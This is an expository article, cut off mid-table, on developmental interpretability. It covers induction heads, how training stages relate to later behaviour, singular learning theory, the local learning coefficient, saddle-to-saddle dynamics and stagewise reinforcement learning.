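# Developmental interpretability: how training stages determine a network's later behaviour

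## What developmental interpretability is and what it tries to show

Developmental interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network form during training, with the aim of explaining, and if possible predicting, what the finished network does. Neural networks are the programs behind current chatbots, translation systems and image classifiers. The wider field of interpretability studies what happens inside these networks rather than testing only their outputs, and most of its work so far has examined networks that have finished training. Researchers in the developmental branch go back through the training run and ask when a given part appeared, what it replaced, and whether the network's later abilities depended on it.

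Much of the motive is safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Tests of its outputs cover a finite set of inputs, and a good score does not show which internal process produced it. Knowing the process might help predict whether the network will still behave well in untested situations.

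### Networks, training and checkpoints

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6.

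Training starts from random parameters and lowers the loss in small steps, by a procedure called gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the parameters at step t. The gradient ∇L lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss on the current batch of data would rise if that parameter grew a little, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Developers usually begin with a long pretraining phase on a very large body of text, then use fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model's own outputs are rewarded. The network's abilities, such as grammar and arithmetic, come from these updates to its parameters rather than from rules that developers write. Because the gradient also depends on the current parameters, the same batch of text can change a network differently early in training than late.

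A checkpoint is a copy of a network's parameters saved at one moment of training. Anyone with a checkpoint can run it like a finished model, and a series of checkpoints records the training run.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer holds a long list of numbers for each position in the text and passes these lists up through a stack of layers, each of which contains two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head compares a "query" computed there with a "key" computed at each position up to that point, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and brings in a mixture of information according to those weights. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic of a layer is a sum:

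output of the layer = its input + what the attention heads add + what the MLP adds

Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ablate one of them, which means replacing it with zero or an average value, and run the network again to see what changes. A mechanism, or circuit, is a set of components that together carry out a computation one can describe. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such descriptions.

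### The induction head

The best-studied mechanism in language models completes repeated patterns such as A B C A B ?, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token. A person who sees the pattern will answer C, but a model that relies only on which tokens usually follow which in its training text has no basis for predicting C.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the sequence "B C ... B", for example, it predicts C. It relies on a "previous-token head" in an earlier layer, which copies into every position some information about the token just before it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. In a later layer, the induction head at the second B forms a query that matches this trace, so it attends to C and raises the probability of C as the next token. The mechanism normally takes two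 layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, the two positions that have to find each other share no information at the outset, and the first layer has to supply it. Two layers of one attention head each, with no MLPs, were enough in the transformers trained for that paper.

The wiring is much harder to trace in large models, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They give the network a repeated sequence of random tokens, which rules out help from memorised phrases. A head counts as an induction head if it attends back to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and its output raises that token's score (copying). On ordinary text, such a head favours "sat on the mat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".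 The rule works for any tokens, so it is a small algorithm rather than a table of common phrases.

In-context learning is a model's ability to predict better by using information in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. It lets a user explain a new task with a few examples. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, in a looser form that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, provide most of this ability. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but mainly correlational for large models.

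### Why study the history of a network

Ablating the induction heads in a finished model may destroy its prediction of C, which establishes that the model now depends on them. Earlier checkpoints show how the model behaved before those heads formed. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, early checkpoints predicted from token frequencies and gained nothing from having seen A B before. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, induction heads formed and the models began to predict C. Barez and colleagues point out that ablation in the final model does not support the stronger claim that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop.

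Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares the study of a finished network to anatomy and the study of its training to embryology, since a structure can have a cause that is no longer visible in the adult. Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist, made a related argument in *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient against methods that examine only a model's final state. She argued that without the history, it is hard to tell a pleasing story about a network from a useful analysis of it. Some structures that look important may be vestigial, having had a function only earlier in training, a possibility that Quanta Magazine (2025) also raised in its account of Saphra's work. An ability may also persist while the components that carry it change, in which case an explanation that is correct for one checkpoint fails for the next.

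No one has a complete description of how a large model computes its output, so training checkpoints are at least extra evidence about which partial descriptions to believe. It seems that someone with a complete description would not need the checkpoints to know how the model arrives at an answer, because a finished network's output depends only on its parameters and input. But that description would still not explain why training produced this computation and not another. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to ask: "why did the model develop this behavior?" An answer could apply to every model that a given training procedure produces, whereas an analysis of one set of weights applies only to that set.

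Biderman and colleagues also name three abilities for judging progress, each harder than the last: predicting a property before the run ends, redirecting a run that is heading toward a bad outcome, and designing training to reliably produce the desired properties. They concede that prediction alone is weak evidence of understanding, because one can fit a curve to past runs without knowing why they followed it. They also accept the objection that deployed systems need repairs now, and present the study of training as a supplement to those repairs.

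### Where the research programme came from

The idea is older than the name "developmental interpretability". In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that simplified networks without nonlinear steps can learn different patterns in the data at different rates, and tend to learn the strongest first. In 2019, Saphra and Adam Lopez found that language models learned syntax before semantics.

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues published a research agenda for developmental interpretability. It came out of a meeting between people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and people working on singular learning theory (SLT). SLT, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is a theory of Bayesian learning for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same function. The agenda took its interest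 in circuits, of which the induction head is a leading example, from mechanistic interpretability. It took from SLT a way of describing how learning can shift abruptly from one kind of solution to another, along with measurable quantities such as the local learning coefficient, which gauges how tightly the loss constrains the parameters near a solution. The working hypothesis was that phase transitions, meaning qualitative changes over a short interval of training, account for enough of a network's structure to organise the whole study around them, though Hoogland and colleagues did not claim that all structure forms this way.

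Timaeus, a nonprofit research group, began pursuing the agenda in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By the time it set out its plans for 2025, it had eight people and about $2.5 million in funding for that year. Its central question is how training data shapes model behaviour, which its researchers try to answer by studying the geometry of the loss. They say, though, that the developmental approach and SLT are separable. Researchers can follow development through behaviour or circuits alone, and they can apply tools from SLT to a network without studying its development.

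In 2026 researchers from Timaeus, including Hoogland and its head of research Daniel Murfet, joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team to found a larger nonprofit, Resolution, first called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist, leads the research, and Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its research covers SLT, game theory, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and several other subjects. The founders expect SLT to help show when in training an intervention would have the most effect, but not what behaviour the intervention should aim for. They say that all of their approaches could fail.

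Researchers define developmental interpretability differently. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for work that seeks a scientific, often mathematical, account of how structure emerges, and they put attempts to forecast and steer training under a separate heading, "interpretability across time". Because the same experiments often serve both, a broader definition is more practical. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a still broader "learning mechanics", which would explain, among other things, how and why the mechanisms found in trained networks form.

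### Four claims about a component and a behaviour

All this work connects a network's internals to its behaviour. The connection can take four forms, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

| | In the finished network | For development |
|---|---|---|
| **Necessary** | Removing the component from the trained network removes the behaviour. | Preventing the component from forming during training keeps the behaviour from appearing. |
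| **Sufficient** | Keeping the component while disabling or neutralising the rest still produces the behaviour. | Supplying the component, or making it form, brings about the behaviour where it would otherwise be absent, or brings it about earlier. |

Researchers test the claims about the finished network with experiments on one set of parameters. Ablation tests whether components are necessary. To test whether they are sufficient, a researcher can keep their normal activity while feeding every other part activity from an input that lacks the relevant information. For A B C A B ?, an induction head alone fails the sufficiency test because it depends on the output of the previous-token head. The two heads together pass it in a small two-layer model. Results in larger models are seldom this clear. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation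 in a behaviour, and that few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient all at once, so necessity and sufficiency are usually matters of degree.

Testing the developmental claims requires altering training and running it again. Observing checkpoints alone cannot establish either claim, because a third change may have caused two things to appear together. The result of an altered run holds for a particular architecture, dataset and length of training, and the intervention may have side effects.

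A case from image classification shows how far the claims can come apart. Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class of picture, say one breed of dog. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured this with an index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class, μ_rest is its average activity for all the others, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The index runs from 0, for a neuron that treats all classes alike, to 1, for a neuron that responds to a single class. Earlier researchers had thought highly selective neurons could help explain how a network works, since each appeared to have a plain meaning. Yet in a finished ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, ablating the most selective neurons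 in the early and middle layers did less damage than ablating neurons at random, so they seemed dispensable once training was over.

Ranadive and colleagues then tracked selectivity through 90 epochs of training, an epoch being one pass through the training images. In those layers it rose sharply during the first epoch and fell back over the next few. To test whether the spike mattered, they added a penalty on selectivity to the loss. A strong penalty from the very start made the network markedly less accurate throughout training. When the same penalty began at epoch 5, the network did almost as well as one without any penalty, and even starting it at epoch 1 did little harm. This makes it hard to attribute the damage to the penalty itself. The network seems to have relied on selectivity in these layers at the beginning of training, but could lose most of it later with little effect on accuracy.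 It is unclear why selectivity helped. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network very early in training behaves almost like a linear one, and that its later layers use crude class signals from the earlier ones as a shortcut.

The result has limits. When the penalty ended after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more further epochs, so it needed early selectivity to learn on the normal schedule but could eventually learn the task without it. Even in the first epochs, ablating random neurons hurt performance more than ablating selective ones, though the importance of the selective neurons changed over time. In the last layers, which have to separate the classes, selective neurons stayed important to the end of training. Rewarding extra selectivity early on did not improve learning, which does not support the idea that selectivity is sufficient for development.

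Conversely, a finished model may depend on one particular attention head, so that ablating it removes a behaviour, even though another head would have learned the same function if that one had been unavailable during training. That particular head is then necessary in the finished network but not for development. Development required at most some head of that type.

"Determines" can have any of the four meanings in the claim that a stage of training determines later behaviour. The claim that class-selective neurons in the early layers determine later behaviour is false if it means that the finished classifier needs them, but true, with the reservation about slow recovery, if it means that training went badly while they were suppressed.

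## Why theory expects training to pass through stages

Researchers found the early spike in class selectivity empirically. A theory of training should explain why stages occur and why simple behaviour tends to come before complex behaviour. The update rule of gradient descent does not obviously produce long pauses followed by sudden changes. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks mathematicians the wider question of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

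Singular learning theory (SLT) explains why an idealised Bayesian learner would pass through stages. For a given amount of data, the learner puts most of its probability on the solution that best balances accuracy and simplicity, and this balance shifts as data accumulate. Real networks train by gradient descent, so SLT's value here depends on how well its results carry over. Other accounts derive a similar sequence directly from gradient descent.

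### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory (SLT) studies the freedom to change a network's parameters without changing its function. For example, if the weight on a neuron's output is zero, the neuron's incoming weights can take any value without changing what the network computes. Statisticians call a model regular if, roughly, every change of parameters changes its predictions, and singular if not. Neural networks are singular, so classical theorems that assume regularity do not apply to them. Some of this freedom is the same everywhere in parameter space, but the freedom that matters for SLT varies from one solution to another.

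The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures this freedom through volume. Take a solution at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is higher by less than some small amount ε. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of this low-loss region, and for small ε it follows a power law:

volume(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. In some cases a power of log(1/ε) also multiplies the right-hand side, but this factor changes much more slowly than ε^λ. Halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), which is why Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify a parameter setting half as far from the best one.

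Three losses with two parameters, u and v, show how the exponent works.

| Loss | Low-loss region | LLC | Volume left after halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | A disc of area πε | 1 | 50% |
| (u + v)² | A strip of width proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 71% |
| u⁴, with v unused | A strip of width proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 84% |

The loss u² + v² is regular, and a regular model with d parameters always has an LLC of d/2, so the LLC here is 1. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example (u + v)², where raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The data determine only the sum u + v, so the LLC is 1/2. A direction in which the loss rises as u⁴ is flatter near the minimum than a parabola and contributes 1/4 to the LLC, and a direction that does not affect the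 loss contributes nothing.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet explained the LLC by counting squares. If the loss near a solution looks like a sum of ten squares, the LLC is 5. If it looks like a sum of eight squares with two parameters free, the LLC is 4. A solution with a lower LLC is simpler in this sense, though it may not be easier for a person to describe.

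### How more data changes the preferred solution

A Bayesian learner does not hold one current set of parameters. It starts with a prior, φ(w), which spreads probability over all possible parameter settings w, and each new example moves probability towards the settings that predicted it well. After n examples, the resulting distribution is the posterior:

posterior(w) ∝ exp(−n L_n(w)) · φ(w)

L_n(w) is the average loss of setting w on the n examples. "Learning" here means the change in this distribution as n grows.

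To compare two solutions, one adds up the posterior probability in a neighbourhood of each. The exponential heavily reduces the weight of settings whose loss exceeds the local minimum by much more than 1/n, and hardly affects those within 1/n of it. By the volume law with ε = 1/n, the settings within that margin occupy a volume of roughly n^(−λ). The total weight of the neighbourhood is therefore about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), where L is the loss at the solution. Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

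F ≈ nL + λ log n

Lower free energy means higher probability. The full formula has further terms that grow more slowly than log n. Watanabe proved it under conditions on the model and data that this rough derivation skips.

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A's and an LLC 10 higher. Relative to A, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 0.01n, and its complexity raises it by 10 log n. The two effects are equal when n / log n = 10 / 0.01 = 1,000, which gives n ≈ 9,100 with natural logarithms. At 9,000 examples, the region around A is still about three times as probable as the region around B. At 10,000, B's region is about 2,700 times as probable as A's. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy.

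SLT researchers call such a switch a Bayesian phase transition. The term is narrower than "phase transition" in training generally, because it refers to a change in the posterior that depends on n, the number of examples. When there are many solutions, the formula predicts a sequence from simple, inaccurate ones to complex, accurate ones. A solution can be missing from the sequence if another always has lower free energy. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC eventually has more probability, and more data doesn't change this.

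The formula becomes accurate only as n grows without limit, but a predicted transition happens at one particular n. In the example, a constant difference between the two free energies would move the crossing, so one has to check in each case whether the neglected terms are small enough.

### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

No one can measure volumes directly in a space with millions or billions of dimensions. The usual estimator, from Edmund Lau and colleagues, instead samples parameter settings near a checkpoint w* and records how far the loss rises. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes noisy gradient steps of the form:

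w ← w − (s/2) · [nβ ∇L_n(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √s · noise

Here s is the step size and the noise is Gaussian. The gradient term pulls the sample towards low loss, the term with γ pulls it back towards the checkpoint, and the noise pushes it around. The estimate is:

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

Ji and colleagues compare the method to dropping marbles near the bottom of a valley and recording how high each one comes to rest. In a direction where the loss rises as a steep parabola, the noise raises the average loss by about 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the contribution such a direction should make to the LLC.

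The inverse temperature β and the localisation strength γ decide which directions count. A higher β (a lower temperature) keeps the samples nearer the bottom of the valley, and a higher γ keeps them nearer the checkpoint. For a purely quadratic loss with curvature μ_i in direction i, the formula that Ji and colleagues give amounts to:

λ̂ = ½ Σ a_i / (1 + a_i), where a_i = nβ μ_i / γ

A direction adds about one half when a_i is far above 1 and almost nothing when a_i is far below 1. Lowering the temperature therefore adds shallower directions to the count, and strengthening the localisation removes them. Researchers often use β = 1/log n, which comes from the theory, but no setting of γ is right for every network. In the billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that standard localisation let the samples move each weight by several times its own size, which changed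 the model's predictions.

An LLC estimate thus depends partly on the sampler, so comparisons between checkpoints need the same settings throughout. The theory also defines the LLC at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training may not be one. In a small network with known solutions, the estimator ranked the solutions correctly but returned negative values at some highly singular points, although a true LLC cannot be negative. Rises and falls in the estimate are easier to trust than its absolute size.

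### A toy model that allows a direct comparison

That small network comes from Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Superposition is the representation of more features than a network has dimensions to hold them, and researchers including Nelson Elhage had introduced the model in 2022 to study it. In the version that matters here, the network compresses six input numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct all six:

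output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Only one of the six inputs is nonzero in any example. The matrix W has one column of two numbers for each input, so one can draw the six columns as arrows in a plane. Inputs whose arrows point in similar directions interfere with each other in the reconstruction.

Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, meaning points where its gradient is zero. In the pentagon solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network does not represent the sixth input. In the hexagon solution, it represents all six. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The LLC rises by 1.5 because moving to the hexagon fixes three parameters that were free to vary, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias,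 and each adds one half.

With these numbers, the two-term free energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 445. Including the constant terms moves the prediction to about 600. To test it, Chen and colleagues generated ten datasets at each of a range of sizes, drew samples from the posterior by a Monte Carlo method, and sorted the samples by polygon. Hexagon samples began to outnumber pentagon samples between 600 and 700 examples. Below about 400 the sorting became unreliable, so agreement with the theory there is weak evidence. Still, the theory predicted a Bayesian phase transition at a modest sample size from coefficients derived on paper.

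Chen and colleagues then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches of data. Some runs began close to a four-sided solution so that training would pass through several high-loss solutions. Another 400 began at samples from the posterior for n = 100. The loss repeatedly levelled off at the values calculated for the known solutions and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. Later researchers looked for this pattern in other networks.

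The two kinds of learning did not match completely, however. No training run switched from the pentagon to the hexagon, a transition the theory had predicted well for the posterior. The longest sequence Chen and colleagues list ends at a pentagon with one positive bias, whose LLC is also 8.5 but whose loss, 0.06180, is higher than the hexagon's. By the free energy formula, that solution ranks below the hexagon once n is large. Chen and colleagues suggest that the move to the hexagon may be possible for SGD but very unlikely at any given step.

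They therefore proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which each transition during training corresponds to a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, but a Bayesian transition need not occur in training. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they saw, and was inconclusive for those two. The hypothesis requires only that the two solutions swap ranks in the posterior, and a third may have most of the probability. On the two leading terms, the plain pentagon and the one with a positive bias swap ranks near n = 1,600, long after the hexagon has become the most probable solution. Yet SGD made the transition between them with a training set of only 1,000 examples. Even where the sequence of solutions agrees, the number of examples in the theory does not correspond to time in training.

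### Explanations from gradient descent itself

Stages also appear in theories that don't use a posterior. The oldest concerns deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network that Saxe and colleagues analysed in 2014. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares such solvable cases to the harmonic oscillator in physics, a simple system that gives intuition for complicated ones.

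Consider one pattern in the data, which passes through a weight u in the first layer and a weight v in the second. The network's response to the pattern is the product uv. Because the effect of changing either weight is proportional to the other, both change slowly when both are tiny. Near zero they follow the equations

dv/dt = s·u and du/dt = s·v

where s is the strength of the pattern, or more exactly a singular value of the correlation between inputs and targets. The weights then grow roughly as e^(st). Starting from size ε, they reach size 1 after a time of about log(1/ε)/s.

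If a network starts with weights of 0.001 and learns two patterns that do not interfere, with strengths 3 and 1, the strong pattern reaches full size at time 2.3. The weak one has then grown only to about 0.01, and it reaches full size at about 6.9. The loss therefore drops, stays almost flat and drops again, although the data and the learning rule have not changed. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, proved a general version of this separation in timing for two-layer networks that are linear in their weights. If several patterns share the greatest strength, the network learns them together.

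A plateau in such a run usually lies near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. "Saddle-to-saddle dynamics" means training that passes close to a series of saddles. Zhang and colleagues explain why networks have so many of them. If a narrow network has a point where the gradient is zero, a wider network can reproduce that point by adding a unit with zero weights or by splitting one unit's contribution between two copies. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and the wide network keeps behaving like a narrower one. Leaving a saddle along such a path adds one effective unit, and the next plateau comes when the network has reduced the loss as far as it can with that many units.

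"Simple" here means having few effective units. The number of units is, for a linear network, the number of independent patterns it has learned; for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the number of kinks in its function; and for an attention model, the number of heads in use. The cause of the delay also varies between networks. In networks that are linear in their weights, as in the example above, the delay arises because some patterns in the data are stronger than others. In simplified attention models, it arises from the random starting weights, because units that start slightly larger grow disproportionately faster.

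This account also predicts that stages should be absent when patterns are equally strong, because there is no gap between drops. Large starting weights can also make the same architecture learn smoothly. The account's results about the loss surface cover general layers, including attention layers, but its detailed analysis of training covers only simple two-layer models and is partly heuristic. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) examines how training leaves the first saddle, where all weights are zero. It shows that on the optimal way out, one direction dominates in the deeper layers. The largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix exceeds every other by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), which is two at layer 16.

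Another explanation is based on the data rather than the parameters. Distributional simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones. In text, the frequencies of single tokens are among the simplest statistics, the frequencies of pairs are more complex, and relations among many tokens are more complex still. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) applies the idea to neural networks, and *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) applies it to the networks behind language models. The early checkpoints that Olsson and colleagues studied fit the idea, since those models predicted from token frequencies before they could complete a repeated pattern. The bias predicts the order of learning but does not by itself predict sudden changes, since a network could move gradually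 from single tokens to pairs to longer relations.

In both SLT and the saddle account, loss falls as complexity rises, so seeing loss step down while complexity steps up doesn't help distinguish them. They differ on timing. In the saddle account, the length of a plateau depends on the starting weights and the strengths of the patterns, and stages occur even with unlimited data. In SLT's Bayesian account, the posterior moves to a more complex solution because the number of examples has grown.

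### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The difference over timing is part of a larger objection to using SLT for neural networks. SLT's central theorems describe a posterior that changes as data accumulate, whereas SGD follows a single path through parameter space and may reuse the same data many times. A posterior can shift between distant regions without passing through the parameters in between, but gradient descent has to pass through them and may be blocked. The missing switch from pentagon to hexagon is an example.

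Researchers who use the theory acknowledge the gap. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between SGD and the posterior "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". In the AXRP interview, Murfet said that the step from Bayesian stages to stages of training had no rigorous justification at the time, and that researchers had to test the predictions empirically. Their reply to the objection is that both kinds of learning depend on the same loss surface. Critical points shape the posterior and also slow gradient descent, so the two should have much in common even if one does not imitate the other. This argument makes a resemblance plausible but does not establish which resemblances hold.

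*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* describes work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who approximated the posterior over functions computed by randomly sampled networks that fit the training data perfectly. These probabilities correlated well with how often SGD-based training found each function. This supports the idea that random sampling and SGD-based training tend to arrive at the same final solutions, but it provides little evidence about the stages training passes through to reach them.

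Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, offers new mathematical support by analysing the path a learner takes. The learner follows the gradient while receiving random noise of equal strength in every direction. As the learning rate becomes very small, the noise moves the parameters around within the set of settings that have zero loss. For example, the loss u⁴v² is zero whenever u = 0 or v = 0. On the line v = 0, away from the crossing point, the loss rises as v² and the LLC is 1/2. On the line u = 0, it rises as u⁴ and the LLC is 1/4. Larsson's calculation suggests that a learner starting on the first line is pulled, on average, towards the crossing with strength 2/|u|, which grows without limit as u approaches 0. Once it reaches the crossing, the learner becomes trapped on the second line and keeps moving along it. Noise alone therefore moves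 it to the solution with the lower LLC, with no reduction in loss and no new data.

The general result covers much more complicated shapes, but Larsson only derives a candidate for the limiting motion and does not prove that the learner's motion converges to it. The analysis also requires the loss to be analytic, a strong form of smoothness that networks with ReLU units generally lack, and the noise to be equal in all directions, unlike the noise from real batches. It uses the loss on one fixed dataset, whereas SLT's large-sample results depend on the average loss over all possible data. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) takes a related approach, treating SGD as a kind of diffusion and using estimates of the LLC.

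Larsson's result also concerns movement at a constant loss, where the LLC falls. It doesn't explain the drops between plateaus, where the loss falls and the LLC rises. The result therefore supports SLT's claim that a learner favours simpler solutions among equally accurate ones, but not its account of when a learner gives up simplicity for accuracy.

### The extension to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning raises the same question in a harder form, because the learner's own actions determine the data it sees. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free energy formula to this setting. They replace the loss with regret, G, the gap between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the current one. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and the "examples" are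 now whole episodes of behaviour. A correction for the fact that different policies produced different episodes lets all of them count in one posterior. The switch between two policies then comes when

n / log n = δλ / δG

where δλ is the increase in LLC and δG the reduction in regret. Apart from the change from loss to regret, this is the equation in the earlier example with solutions A and B.

The theorem requires that no possible episode earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, but chance events can make it fail. The policies that matter for stages are intermediate ones that are only locally optimal, and these may need a further condition that researchers have to verify separately.

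Elliott and colleagues tested the qualitative prediction on a simple game in which a mouse has to reach cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The network first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. It went straight to the cheese only in the last stage. Across 25 training runs, the average estimated local learning coefficient was about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The estimate jumped at the transitions between stages, while regret fell.

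During the last stage, the LLC estimate gradually fell again, although the policy hardly changed. This fits the drift towards lower LLC that Larsson describes, but the experiment does not show that the same mechanism caused it.

The stages depended on the set-up. If the cheese was always in the corner, going there was all the network needed to learn, and if the cheese's location was always random, the corner-seeking stages did not appear. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for the main experiment because those settings most often produced two transitions. When they made the agent value distant rewards more highly, the second stage came later or vanished. The formula predicts this delay, because such an agent loses less by taking an indirect route, so δG is smaller and the switch needs more episodes. But a smaller difference in reward would also slow ordinary gradient descent, so a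 stricter test would compare the number of episodes before each transition with the number that the formula predicts.

Reinforcement learning narrows one part of the gap, because new episodes arrive throughout training and n can grow with the number of steps. Elliott and colleagues nevertheless leave open the exact relation between their posterior and SGD. If the analogy holds, it matters for safety, because a policy with the wrong aim can have more posterior probability than the intended one whenever its advantage in simplicity, δλ, is greater than (n / log n) · δG. A mouse whose training stopped in the second stage would look competent in many episodes while heading for the corner. On this view, an early policy may follow a different rule altogether, which further training would have to replace rather than refine.

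All these direct comparisons use small networks and simple tasks. The loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly, with few visible plateaus, and in the AXRP interview Murfet said it was still unclear whether Bayesian phases matter for very large models. A smooth curve does not rule them out, because the loss averages over many things a model learns at different times. Murfet's group studied transformers with about three million parameters. Murfet said that looking for stages in the loss curve alone "would feel like tea leaf reading", but the group found them by tracking the LLC and the models' behaviour.

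## Detecting stages from saved checkpoints

To divide a training run into stages, a researcher has to choose something to measure at each checkpoint and a rule for when a change in that measurement counts as a boundary, because nothing in a checkpoint marks its stage. Some methods work only if the researcher already knows which ability or component to look for, while others detect any large change, which the researcher then has to interpret. No method can date an event more precisely than the interval between two checkpoints.

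### The loss curve and the in-context learning score

A loss curve normally falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. In models with two or more layers, Olsson and colleagues found a single period in training when the loss began to fall faster again, leaving a bump in the curve. The bump did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or other settings. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, had no bump. The loss averages over so many tokens that a new skill such as arithmetic would hardly change it. A visible bump therefore suggests a widespread change in the model's predictions, although the curve doesn't show what that change is.

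For that, one needs a measure of a particular ability. Olsson and colleagues used this one, averaged over many texts:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

Subtracting the loss at token 50 from the loss at token 500 in the same checkpoint removes improvements that help equally at both positions, leaving the benefit of 450 more tokens of context. If the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, a typical probability for the correct token is then e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as high at token 500. In the models that Olsson and colleagues followed, the loss at token 500 was lower by less than 0.15 before roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training, and by about 0.4 after roughly 5 billion. The difference then stayed the same for the rest of training, and was similar in large and small models.

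The positions 50 and 500 are arbitrary, so Olsson and colleagues also looked at how the loss fell along the whole text. Before the window, the loss largely stopped falling around token 50. After the window, it kept falling well past that point, so the jump doesn't depend on the two positions chosen. The flat score after the window is harder to interpret, because loss at token 50 keeps falling throughout training, and maintaining a gap of 0.4 below a lower baseline probably takes more skill. The model may therefore have kept learning new ways to use its context.

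Olsson and colleagues compared the model's predictions at the start and end of the window for individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The model became better at completing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would make this mistake, but a general improvement in prediction would not explain it.

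### Cutting the LLC curve at its plateaus

A score for one ability can detect only the stage it was designed to detect. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters and requires no guess about what the network is learning. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints with the same sampler settings, fitted a smooth curve through the estimates, and calculated the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed stage boundaries where the slope was zero or close to zero because, in the Bayesian theory, a learner stays near one solution before moving to the next. They searched each stage for changes in the network only after dividing the run.

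Their language model was a two-layer transformer with no MLPs and about three million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a public collection of English text.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What formed |
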